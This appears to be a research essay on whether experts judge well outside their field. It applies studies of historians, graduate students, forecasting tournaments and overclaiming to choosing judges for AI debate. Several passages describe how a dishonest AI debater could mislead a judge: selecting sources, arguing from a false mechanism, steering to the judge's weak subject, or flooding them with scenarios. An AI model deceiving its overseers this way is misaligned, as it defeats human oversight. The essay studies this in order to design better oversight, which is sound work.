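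Wineburg also asked everyone to rank the documents by how much they trusted them. The average correlation between two historians' rankings was 0.65, compared with 0.14 for the students. All the historians ranked a school textbook last, below a historical novel, while three students ranked it at or near the top. The historians had good reason to distrust the textbook, because it described the colonists as standing their ground, which contradicted the eyewitness accounts from both sides.

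Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, and Wineburg deliberately chose documents that didn't settle what had happened. The students were also teenagers, so some of the difference could be due to age, ability or education rather than training in history. But historians do at least seem to keep asking who wrote something, and why, when they read outside their period.

The conclusions historians drew from this habit were less reliable. When the president of Yale wrote in 1775 that the British commander believed the "peasants" had fired first, the expert on Japan took the word as a sign of the president's class prejudice. Wineburg points out that it could simply have meant people who worked the land, although by then it was also used as an insult. In a pilot interview, an expert on Portuguese colonization thought the writer of the same passage sounded like a high Episcopalian, but Yale was Congregationalist.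 Both historians asked a sensible question about the author but answered it with knowledge that didn't quite fit.

*Reading Abraham Lincoln* (Wineburg, 1998), a later study of two historians, looks more closely at what experts can work out when they read outside their field. Wineburg gave seven documents about slavery and race to a Lincoln specialist and to another professor of American history who had not studied the period closely since graduate school. The specialist saw immediately that Lincoln avoided basing his case against slavery on religion. He also knew why it mattered that Lincoln said Black people were "perhaps" not equal to white people in moral or intellectual endowment. Leaving the question open was a liberal position in the 1850s, which a modern reader can easily miss.

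The other historian was soon confused. He asked about four questions per document and kept going back to earlier documents to check whether Lincoln or his opponent had brought God into the argument. By the end he had reached roughly the interpretation the specialist started with. Wineburg compares him to a number theorist in an experiment by the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld. The number theorist had been away from geometry for years but solved a geometry problem, while students who knew more geometry got stuck.

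This kind of persistence would be valuable in a judge, but it worked for the historian partly because the documents contained what he needed and he could reread them as often as he liked. In an AI debate, the debaters choose most of what the judge reads, so a judge who rereads two misleading summaries of a trial may only become more familiar with them.

### Statistics in everyday life

Training in some fields improves reasoning well outside those fields. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan. They compared first-year students with third-year students and retested many of the first-years two years later.

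In one question, a mayor defended an unpopular police chief by saying that crime had fallen by 12% since the chief took office. The students had to pick the evidence that would most damage this defence. To find the right answer, that crime had fallen by 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size, they had to notice that the mayor's claim needed a control group. Another question asked why the leading baseball batter averages around .450 after two weeks of a season when nobody has ever finished a season that high. Part of the answer is that luck evens out over more games.

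Two years of training in psychology or medicine substantially improved students' scores on questions like these. Law and chemistry students didn't improve significantly. Lehman and colleagues think this is because medicine and psychology deal constantly with uncertain events and with causes that are hard to separate. Medical students learn, for example, that tests can give false positives, and that coffee can look more harmful than it is because smokers tend to drink more of it. Chemistry students rarely face such problems in their first years.

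The researchers repeated part of the experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles. Students in the more social branches of psychology scored 41% in their first year and 64% in their third. Chemistry students went from 29% to 34%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students in the more biological and experimental branches of psychology scored lower in their third year, though there were fewer than ten of them in each year. Studying a science is therefore not enough by itself, and the students who improved had practised applying the rules to messy human situations.

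Not all abstract training works this well. In a classic puzzle, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and people must test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Few realize that they need to turn over the A and the 7. Yet people easily see which receipts to check if every receipt over $20 needs a signature on the back, although the logic is the same. Lehman and colleagues describe earlier research in which even a full course in logic didn't help students with such problems, but brief training on obligations, which people already understand from daily life, helped. For developers who want to prepare judges for unfamiliar debates, lessons on missing control groups seem more promising than lessons on formal logic.

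The Michigan results suggest that medical school helps the hospital's oncologist judge arguments outside medicine. They are probably the best evidence here against a strict version of the first premise, because the questions came from outside medicine and had right answers. But the questions were multiple-choice, so the students only had to recognize the best objection. A debate judge has a similar task if the opponent raises that objection, but otherwise has to think of it unaided, which is harder.

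### Intuition and feedback

Experts also rely on hunches. An oncologist may feel that a claim about a tumour is wrong before being able to explain why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman, known for studying errors in judgment, and Klein, known for studying skilled professionals, agreed that whether such a hunch deserves trust depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its patterns. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that learning from experience requires immediate and accurate feedback.

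Doctors get feedback on some questions and not on others. An anaesthetist can see within minutes how a patient responds to a dose, but an oncologist whose patient survives after screening never sees what would have happened without it. The oncologist in Donald Berry's anecdote about mammography had plenty of experience, but lead-time bias could have produced the same observations even if screening did not prolong lives.

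An expert's intuition can fail inside their field as well as outside it, so the limits of reliable intuition may not match the limits of the field. A judge's sense that one AI debater is more trustworthy also deserves little weight at first. Few oncologists, for example, have judged enough debates to learn what a misleading one looks like, and in real use there may be nobody who can tell them whether their verdicts were right.

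Developers could have judges practice on debates with known answers and tell them the result straight away. This would give judges feedback, but the signs of a bad argument that they learn to spot may disappear if the developers keep training the debaters to win. In that case, results from practice with a fixed set of debaters would overstate the judges' skill.

### What the oncologist can still check

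Suppose the advocate of the screening test says that cancer deaths in a nearby city fell by 12% after its hospitals adopted it. This argument has the same form as the police chief's defence. The oncologist needs no special knowledge of statistics or health economics to ask what happened in cities that didn't adopt the test, because the flaw is visible in the claim itself.

The five-year survival figures are harder to judge because they seem to include a control group. They compare patients whose cancer was found by screening with patients whose cancer was found through symptoms, so a judge who has learned only to look for a comparison will find one. This may help explain why so many of the doctors surveyed by Wegwarth and colleagues took better survival as proof that screening saves lives, even though medical training improves statistical reasoning. A judge from another field may need the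 opponent to identify the bias, but can then check it with simple arithmetic, as in the example of the patients who all die at 70.

Now suppose the hospital has replaced the oncologist with a statistician, and the advocate falsely claims that harmless tumours never release the molecules that the test detects, so the test cannot cause overdiagnosis. The opponent can say this is false, but the statistician then hears two confident, conflicting statements about biology and cannot use general rules of reasoning to work out which molecules a tumour releases.

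The statistician still has some ways to check the claim. If a trial followed its participants for long enough, the data might show that screening had found extra cancers that never appeared in the unscreened group, which would suggest that the mechanism was wrong. The statistician could also ask for the sources and check who wrote them, as Wineburg's historians did. But there may be no such trial yet, and the sources may be as hard to assess as the original claim. The outsiders in GPQA had unrestricted web access and plenty of time, and still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong.

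The first premise is therefore too pessimistic about how well experts reason outside their field, but roughly right about their grasp of specialist facts. They can often see that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, especially when somebody points it out and their own training dealt with similar problems. They are much worse at spotting false evidence, so a debater could mislead them more easily by reasoning carefully from a false mechanism than by leaving out a control group.

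## What forecasting tournaments show about experts inside and outside their field

The experiments on psychologists and historians involved only a few experts each. Researchers have tested hundreds more by asking them to predict events in politics, economics and technology. The best-known finding is that political experts predict only slightly better than chance. The same experts did about as well outside their specialty as inside it, which matters more for the case against a single expert judge.

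### How to score a forecast

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain isn't simply right or wrong, whether or not it rains. Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A hospital could score an oncologist's verdicts the same way.

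Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each consider ten disputed borders, three of which will move in the next decade. Ana knows only how often borders move, so she gives each one a 30% chance of moving. Ben and Carla pick out the same five borders as risky, including the three that will move. Ben gives the risky borders a 60% chance and the others 0%, while Carla gives the risky ones 90% and the others 10%.

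| | Five risky borders (three move) | Other five borders (none move) | Brier score | Part due to poor calibration | Part due to poor discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% | 0% | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Carla | 90% | 10% | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Carla's penalty is 0.01 for each of the three risky borders that moved, 0.81 for each of the two that did not, and 0.01 for each of the other five. The total is 1.70, or 0.17 per forecast.

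Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. Ana and Ben are perfectly calibrated, but only 60% of the borders that Carla gave a 90% chance of moving did move. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Ben and Carla are equally good at this, and Ana can't do it at all.

Ballantyne's advice to lower one's confidence would help Carla, who could match Ben's score just by making her forecasts less extreme. It wouldn't help Ana, who is already as cautious as she should be but can't tell one border from another. A judge from outside the field could have either problem, and only Carla's is easy to fix.

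### Political experts and their specialties

The psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in prediction during the Cold War, after hearing renowned experts contradict one another about the Soviet Union. According to A Medley of Potpourri's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he spent 20 years collecting 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts, who had more than 12 years' experience on average. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

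The experts forecast events inside and outside their specialties. As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they assigned probabilities to three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election. Tetlock compared their forecasts with those of an imaginary chimpanzee that gives each outcome a one-in-three chance.

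In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than the experts, a result that Collins says commentators on the book rarely mention.

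Tetlock found that experts were no more accurate on questions in their own specialty than on other questions. He called the people forecasting outside their specialty "dilettantes", which has caused some confusion. While reviewing the evidence for a research consultancy in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities, Yagudin and Arb (2022) remembered Tetlock's book as showing that talented generalists could match experts, but on checking they found that the dilettantes were also experts with PhDs, working outside their precise area. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, specialists also overestimated the chance of rare events more than the dilettantes did.

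Tetlock's book has a reputation for being harder on experts than its results are. The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise* quotes a review which says that, on one of Tetlock's measures, the experts would have done better by assigning equal probabilities to all three outcomes. The Monkey Cage (2012), a blog by political scientists, complained that a newspaper article had used the research selectively to attack their discipline. Tetlock rejects the claim that his experts were no better than chimps. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, he called using the book to justify ignoring expert opinion on Brexit a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

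The experts had very little extra accuracy in their specialty, so their accuracy didn't collapse when they left it. Gardner and Tetlock think that, in politics and economics, more knowledge stops improving predictions at about the level of someone who reads a good newspaper attentively. A specialist on Korea who forecasts an election in Brazil probably still knows that much, but most undergraduates probably don't.

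These results don't fit well with the first premise, that an expert's advantage ends near the edge of the field. Experts outside their specialty still did better than students, and almost as well as specialists. This is only mildly reassuring about out-of-field judges, because we would see the same pattern if nobody knew much about the questions.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

The better forecasters among Tetlock's experts differed from the rest in how they thought, rather than in their qualifications or politics. He used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things, combine ideas from different traditions, and are comfortable with contradictions. Gardner and Tetlock say that hedgehogs were more likely to call things "certain" or "impossible", and that they did much worse than random guessing.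 Foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes beat the rule that predicted more of the same.

Foxes were also better at changing their minds. When an event surprised them, they moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, according to Collins, while hedgehogs moved theirs 19% as far and sometimes in the wrong direction. A hedgehog seems like a poor judge for a cross-field debate. A hedgehog oncologist might treat every question about screening as a question about how tumours grow, and not change their mind when the statistics contradicted them.

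Hospitals might appoint hedgehogs anyway. Tetlock reports in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book, that the media value almost the opposite qualities from those that make a good forecaster, because they want pundits who can defend their position in an ideological argument. An institution that chooses a well-known expert may therefore get someone whose reputation rests on sounding certain.

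But foxes have a weakness that matters for debate. Collins describes an exercise in which Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Tetlock then divided the possibilities into detailed scenarios, with different election and referendum results and economic conditions, and asked for the probability of each. Since only one scenario could happen, the probabilities should have added up to 1. They added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes. Even after the experts adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, the exercise had reduced the foxes' accuracy to about the hedgehogs' level.

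The scenarios gave the experts more detailed things to imagine about Canada, but no new evidence. An advocate of the screening test could do something similar by describing a dozen ways an early diagnosis might save a life. An open-minded judge could give each a reasonable-sounding probability and end up far too optimistic about the test. Nobody was trying to persuade Tetlock's experts, so the exercise isn't a direct test of rhetoric. But it suggests that choosing the most open-minded judge could be a mistake if the debaters control which possibilities the judge thinks about.

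### Questions that experts have already settled

The economist Bryan Caplan raised what seems to be the most important objection to generalizing from Tetlock's experts. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he points out that Tetlock avoided questions that would strike specialists as dumb, which removed most of the questions on which a field has reached a solid consensus. He concludes that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but that the research doesn't show they are overconfident about their field's core findings.

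This selection would also hide much of the accuracy experts lose outside their field. A statistician would think it a dumb question whether better survival proves that screening saves lives, yet most of the American doctors Wegwarth and colleagues surveyed got it wrong. If Tetlock had asked questions like this, the specialists would presumably have done well and the dilettantes much worse, as happened with the science questions in GPQA.

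GPQA's writers deliberately looked for questions that outsiders would get wrong, while Tetlock looked for questions that specialists would find hard. The first method widens the measured gap between specialists and outsiders and the second narrows it, so neither gap is a good estimate for the questions in an AI debate. A debate about screening would contain both kinds. Nobody can be sure how much the test will cost in ten years, and an oncologist's guess may be nearly as good as an economist's. But statisticians settled the point about survival rates long ago, and the oncologist could be at a serious disadvantage on it.

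### Nuclear weapons and borders

A later study gives some support to the idea that specialists do better when there is more to learn from their field. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had also asked some people for forecasts covering the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored these forecasts after the last deadline passed in 2022 and reported the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

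One set of questions was about which countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons and carry out a test explosion. The other, which Tetlock asked only in 1997, was about which countries would split up or have their borders changed. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly enough to give forecasters a chance, whereas predicting who will be president in 25 years would be hopeless. A question such as whether Iceland will build a bomb would have been too easy.

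| | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Part due to poor calibration | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Part due to poor discrimination | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 0.09 |
| Average 25-year forecast for changes that happened | 72% | 52% | 37% | 41% |
| Average 25-year forecast for changes that didn't happen | 9% | 13% | 14% | 14% |

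The nuclear specialists were clearly better than the others, by 0.40 standard deviations. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't just more alarmed about every country. On borders, the specialists' score was slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Almost all of the nuclear specialists' advantage came from discrimination. The others were about as well calibrated, so they resembled Ana more than Carla. They had a reasonable sense of how often countries acquire nuclear weapons but were worse at predicting which ones would. This is somewhat hopeful for out-of-field judges, because it means people can lack specialist knowledge without being badly overconfident. However, 65% of all the forecasts were zero, and it is fairly easy to be well calibrated about events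 that hardly ever happen.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists did better because building a bomb depends on engineering principles that are much clearer than the causes of secession. They also think much of what the specialists knew might come down to four questions. Does the country have an active weapons programme? Does it think its existence is under threat? Could alliances or treaties reassure it? Could sanctions, military strikes or offers of help make it give up the programme?

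If that is right, an honest debater could teach an outsider much of the specialists' method in a few minutes. But a dishonest debater could supply four plausible questions that lead to the wrong countries, and an outsider with no record of past cases would have trouble telling them from the specialists' questions.

The evidence is thin, as the researchers admit. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of whom counted as nuclear specialists, and 34 took part in 1997, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine border specialists. In 1988, people qualified as specialists by saying they had spent a good part of their career on the subject. In 1997 they rated their own expertise, and those who rated themselves highly were supposed to have written about the subject. Forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and could not give any probability between zero and 10%.

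The nuclear result also depends heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only three countries on the list that openly acquired nuclear weapons. The specialists' lead held up in several checks, including one in which the researchers treated Iran as having acquired them too. But Tetlock and colleagues warn against sweeping conclusions from "so wobbly an evidentiary base", and they chose the questions to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

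The comparison group consisted of highly educated generalists, not laypeople. There were more nuclear specialists than border specialists in 1997, so at least two of the people counted as outsiders on borders were specialists on nuclear weapons. The study is therefore better evidence of how specialists compare with other well-informed people than of how either group compares with the public.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

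The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, was much larger and did include the public. Its 169 participants forecast dangers to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Some were experts in these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, who had excellent records of predicting world events but not necessarily any special knowledge of these dangers.

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts forecasting in their own domain were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which put them at about the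 third percentile.

The pattern is the same as in Tetlock's original research, with a small difference between specialists and capable generalists and a very large one between both groups and everyone else. This suggests that skill at judging probabilities can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, at least on questions like these. An expert who moves to another field may still do worse than a superforecaster, because the superforecasters, unlike the experts, were selected for the accuracy of their forecasts.

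The questions may also have been a poor test of knowledge, because experts can't gain much advantage when a simple prediction is usually right. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

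AI was an exception to "more of the same", and experts forecast it better. The tournament included four questions on how well AI systems would perform on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts gave the actual outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. For a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Both groups badly underestimated AI, but superforecasters were further off, even with their excellent general habits.

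The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology as well as AI, but their climate forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in the technologies they study, which happened to be right for AI. That would explain both results without assuming that knowledge matters most when a field is changing quickly.

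### Four months of argument

The tournament's organisers also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for experts to contribute knowledge, superforecasters to contribute skill at prediction, and the two groups to converge on good estimates. The groups did not converge, and experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about the long-term threat from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

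Superforecasters were mostly outsiders to AI research, and they were hard to persuade even though experts spent months telling them why AI was dangerous. The experts were hard to persuade too. Anyone worried about AI debate might have expected outsiders to be easy to sway, but in that case some of the experts' arguments should have worked.

A judge who resists every argument isn't a good judge, though. If either the superforecasters or the experts were wrong about AI risk, that group ignored sound arguments for four months. It's too early to tell which group was right about the long term, and the short-term record doesn't help, because the institute found that the more accurate forecasters didn't consistently favour either side's view of the long-term risks.

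Debate judges also differ from the tournament's participants, who arrived with opinions, often held for years. Many participants had probably heard the main arguments before. The oncologist may have no opinion about whether a particular blood test is cost-effective and nothing to rely on except what the debaters say. The tournament is therefore better evidence about how people defend views they already hold than about how they form one on an unfamiliar question.

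### Did amateurs beat the intelligence agencies?

People who think general judgment can replace specialist knowledge often cite another result, from a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2013. The tournament had more than 200 questions, on subjects ranging from oil prices to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers who recruited volunteers, trained them, and combined their forecasts, won. Each year, the project named its most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". Journalists later reported that its top forecasters were 30% better than intelligence officers with access to classified information.

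According to technicalities and colleagues, the comparison behind this claim actually set the intelligence analysts' prediction market, where people trade on the outcomes of events, against the project's best method of combining forecasts. That method gave more weight to people with good records and relevant expertise, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100%. Its average error was 34.7% lower than the market's. The researchers picked it as the best of about twenty methods after seeing the results, though several others did nearly as well. None of the comparisons used superforecasters alone.

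When the project's volunteers and the analysts both used prediction markets, they did about equally well. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse. Much of the project's advantage therefore probably came from how it combined forecasts rather than from the people who made them. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) estimate that better ways of combining forecasts improved accuracy by about 35% over a plain average, compared with roughly 10% each for recruiting better forecasters, training them and having them work together. The baselines for these percentages differ from those in the comparison with the analysts, but the figures make the explanation believable.

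The analysts may not have been working inside their fields. A reader commenting on the review by technicalities and colleagues points out that analysts chose which questions to answer. Some may have kept to their specialty, while others may have used the tournament as a break from it. An expert on the Horn of Africa, for example, might have forecast the price of the rouble. If so, the comparison was partly between volunteers and experts working outside their fields.

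Fairer comparisons show much smaller differences between forecasters and experts. In the best study that technicalities and colleagues found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. In the only one that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. Technicalities and colleagues also think that knowledge of the field may be more valuable in technical subjects such as machine learning.

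Superforecasters do have real skill, however. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters' accuracy didn't fall back toward the average from one year to the next, as it would have if they had only been lucky. The questions also covered so many subjects that few superforecasters can have been specialists in more than a small share of them. This is good evidence for Irving and Askell's hope that some ability to judge carries over to subjects the judge doesn't know well.

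That ability seems easier to find by testing people than by reading their CVs. Slate Star Codex Abridged describes research in which academics and online workers predicted the results of an experiment. Online workers who predicted well on the first half of the questions matched the academics on the second half, and full professors with many citations did no better than PhD students. A developer might find better debate judges by giving candidates a short test with known answers than by choosing from a list of distinguished oncologists.

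### From predicting to judging

A debate judge has some advantages over a forecaster. The future may be impossible to predict, but many debates are about something that is already true or false, and at least one debater may know which it is. The judge also hears each debater's objections to the other's case.

Forecasting results are hard to apply to judging debates. In Tetlock's research, specialists did about as well as experts forecasting outside their field, partly because nobody could foresee most of the events. On a question with a known answer, the specialist could do much better, so the forecasting results probably understate how much accuracy experts lose when they judge facts outside their field. That loss could be smaller if the debaters explain those facts honestly and clearly. No forecasting tournament separates these two effects.

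Tournament organisers also do not target a particular forecaster's weak subjects when they choose questions. In the 1997 forecasts, a specialist on nuclear weapons answered questions about both nuclear weapons and borders, and a good performance on one could offset a bad one on the other. A debater could move the whole argument to the judge's weak subject, so the judge's average accuracy across subjects would be a poor guide to how often the judge is right in debates.

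Most importantly, forecasters don't face debaters trying to win their vote. They decide what to read, can change their estimates as news comes in, and gain nothing from believing a fluent but misleading account. The persuasion tournament came closest to a debate, but its organisers didn't give some participants a plain argument and others a more polished version of the same one, so it can't show how much presentation matters. A hospital could learn from a tournament that its oncologist accurately predicts trial results in every branch of medicine, but it still wouldn't know how well the oncologist would judge when an AI system that had read all the trials chose which ones to mention.

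## Whether experts notice where their competence ends

An oncologist who can't follow a statistical argument does much less harm if they realize it. Suppose they pick the right side in 90% of debates that depend on oncology and in half of those that depend on something else, and the hospital gives them 50 of each. If they can tell which debates lie outside oncology, they can hand those to somebody else and get 45 of the 50 oncology debates right. If they can't, they judge all 100 and get about 70 right, and nobody knows which verdicts were guesses. An oncologist who recognizes the limit could also judge the debates outside oncology but attach a low probability to those verdicts.

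The case against a single expert judge depends on the assumption that experts often don't notice where their competence ends. Psychologists have mostly tested whether people know the limits of their knowledge about one subject, which is a slightly different question.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, studied "overclaiming", in which people say they know about things that don't exist. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, a hundred people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms were invented ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit"). People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely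 to claim knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

To test whether feeling knowledgeable causes overclaiming, the researchers gave some people an easy quiz about famous American cities, and gave others a very hard quiz or none. The easy quiz made people think they knew more about American geography, and they then claimed to know more places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. An AI debater might be able to have a similar effect on the oncologist by opening with several points about tumours that the oncologist already understands.

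Even after the researchers warned that some biology terms would be fictitious, people who considered themselves knowledgeable were more likely than others to claim familiarity with "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual". However, the warning didn't identify the fictitious terms. An opponent in a debate can point to a particular claim and say what is wrong with it, which seems more likely to work than a general warning.

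The British Psychological Society concluded from this research that experts can struggle to tell when a question is beyond them, but the participants were people who considered themselves knowledgeable, and many weren't experts. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) later combined 17 studies and also compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. They found that real knowledge of a topic made people somewhat less likely to overclaim, while feeling like an expert made them more likely to. Knowledgeable people also seemed to recognize terms more automatically, whereas others thought about an invented term for longer and could persuade themselves that it was familiar.

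This protection comes from knowing the topic, so an oncologist presumably loses it when a debate moves to statistics. It is less clear whether they also stop feeling like an expert. In the 2015 experiments, people who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed specifically about biology, so confidence in one subject didn't simply spread to all the others. The oncologist would be most at risk when a question from another field seems medical.

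A little training in the other field could make experts more likely to overestimate what they know about it. Atir and Dunning (2025), in *Learning More Than You Can Know*, followed students through introductory courses. According to INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025), students' claims to know invented financial terms rose by 56% after a semester of finance, compared with 8% among students taking a different subject. Students who took a course on psychology and law were still overclaiming more than before two years later. In another experiment, one short lesson on GPS technology produced the effect.

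Atir and Dunning say this happened because the students had come to think of themselves as experts and had learned just enough to guess what an unfamiliar term might mean. Most oncologists are probably in the same position with statistics, which they have studied to some extent but don't specialize in. Dunning warns in the INFORMS article that people who feel they have mastered a topic can become more reluctant to ask for help or accept a specialist's judgment, and the hospital would want its oncologist to do both.

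### Explaining what one has forgotten

Recognizing a term takes much less knowledge than explaining how something works. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a method in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood objects such as zippers and can openers, write step-by-step explanations of a few of them, and then rate themselves again. Their ratings fell because writing the explanations had shown them what they didn't know. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as national capitals, or of procedures, such as cooking pasta.

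Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, tested whether people with specialized education overestimate their own understanding. More educated people judged their understanding accurately on generally familiar topics, but overestimated it on topics related to their college major, apparently because they didn't realize how much detail they had forgotten.

The illusion was therefore inside the field of training. This is nearly the opposite of what would support the case against a single expert judge, since it suggests that educated people can be more realistic about topics they haven't formally studied. The "experts" in this research were people with bachelor's degrees, who may have stopped using what they learned. A practising oncologist uses much of their knowledge of tumours every day, but may not have thought about lead-time bias since an exam in medical school. On that topic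 they may be more like Fisher and Keil's graduates than a working expert.

A hospital could use the method by asking the oncologist to write out, before giving a verdict, why better survival would show that the test saves lives. Getting stuck would probably expose a gap in the oncologist's reasoning. But a doctor who believes that longer survival after diagnosis means longer life can write that down without getting stuck.

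### Confidence in wrong answers

In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) quizzed experts and non-experts on climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and asked how confident they were in each answer. The experts were less overconfident on average because they got more answers right and were correctly confident about those, as the John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game* explains. But when experts were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts who were wrong.

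This could cause trouble if an expert takes the same habits into another field. In the following made-up example, overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers.

| | Answers right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in their field | 80% | 90% | 80% | 88% | 8 points |
| Layperson | 50% | 75% | 65% | 70% | 20 points |
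| Same expert outside their field | 50% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 35 points |

The expert in the table is the least overconfident person in their own field and the most overconfident outside it, even though they behave the same way in both. Han and Dunning tested experts only on their own subjects, so they didn't show that this happens. The nuclear forecasts in Tetlock's research are some evidence against it, because non-specialists were nearly as well calibrated as specialists.

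### The Dunning-Kruger effect

Ballantyne uses the Dunning-Kruger effect to explain why trespassers don't notice that they are trespassing. In 1999, Kruger and Dunning tested people on skills such as logical reasoning and grammar and asked how well they had done. According to *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, a paper that looks for a similar pattern in people's views of their appearance, the worst performers greatly overestimated themselves, while the best performers, if anything, underestimated themselves. Kruger and Dunning thought that people who lack a skill also can't see that they lack it.

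But the same pattern can appear when skilled and unskilled people have equally poor insight and generally believe they are a bit better than average. Suppose everyone thinks they did better than 60% of the people who took a test. Those in the bottom quarter beat about 12.5% of people on average, so they overestimate themselves by 47.5 percentage points. Those in the top quarter beat about 87.5%, so they underestimate themselves by 27.5 points.

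Regression to the mean adds to the pattern. Test scores depend partly on luck, so the lowest scorers include some people who were unlucky and would do better on another test. Their opinion of their own ability may be reasonable even though it's far above their score.

*Skill and self-knowledge* removed one source of this problem by measuring skill on a separate set of trials. The Dunning-Kruger pattern still appeared, but it came overwhelmingly from differences in performance, while differences in people's ability to monitor themselves contributed almost nothing or slightly reduced it. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, also explain the pattern statistically, and the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* reports another study that attributes it to flawed analysis. However, some of Kruger and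 Dunning's original experiments, and some later ones, suggest that regression to the mean isn't the whole explanation.

Ballantyne probably shouldn't rely on this effect, but the statistical objection isn't very reassuring about debate judges. *Skill and self-knowledge* also describes people in general as rather poor at estimating their own performance. If so, an oncologist's accuracy could drop sharply outside oncology without the oncologist noticing much difference. However, these experiments compare different people on the same task, not one person inside and outside their field.

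### Reputation and accuracy

A hospital could also ask other people whether the oncologist is competent to judge the debate. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested how well experts predict their own accuracy and one another's. In six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, 123 people working in areas such as medicine, epidemiology, ecology and plant and animal health rated how well they and the others would do on factual questions about the workshop's subject, then estimated the answers.

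Self-ratings agreed closely with colleagues' ratings, with a correlation of 0.85, even in workshops where most people had only heard one another speak for about a minute about their qualifications and experience. But the colleagues' ratings predicted accuracy poorly. Their correlations with accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the participants discussed the questions and from −0.12 to 0.47 afterwards, and none was statistically significant.

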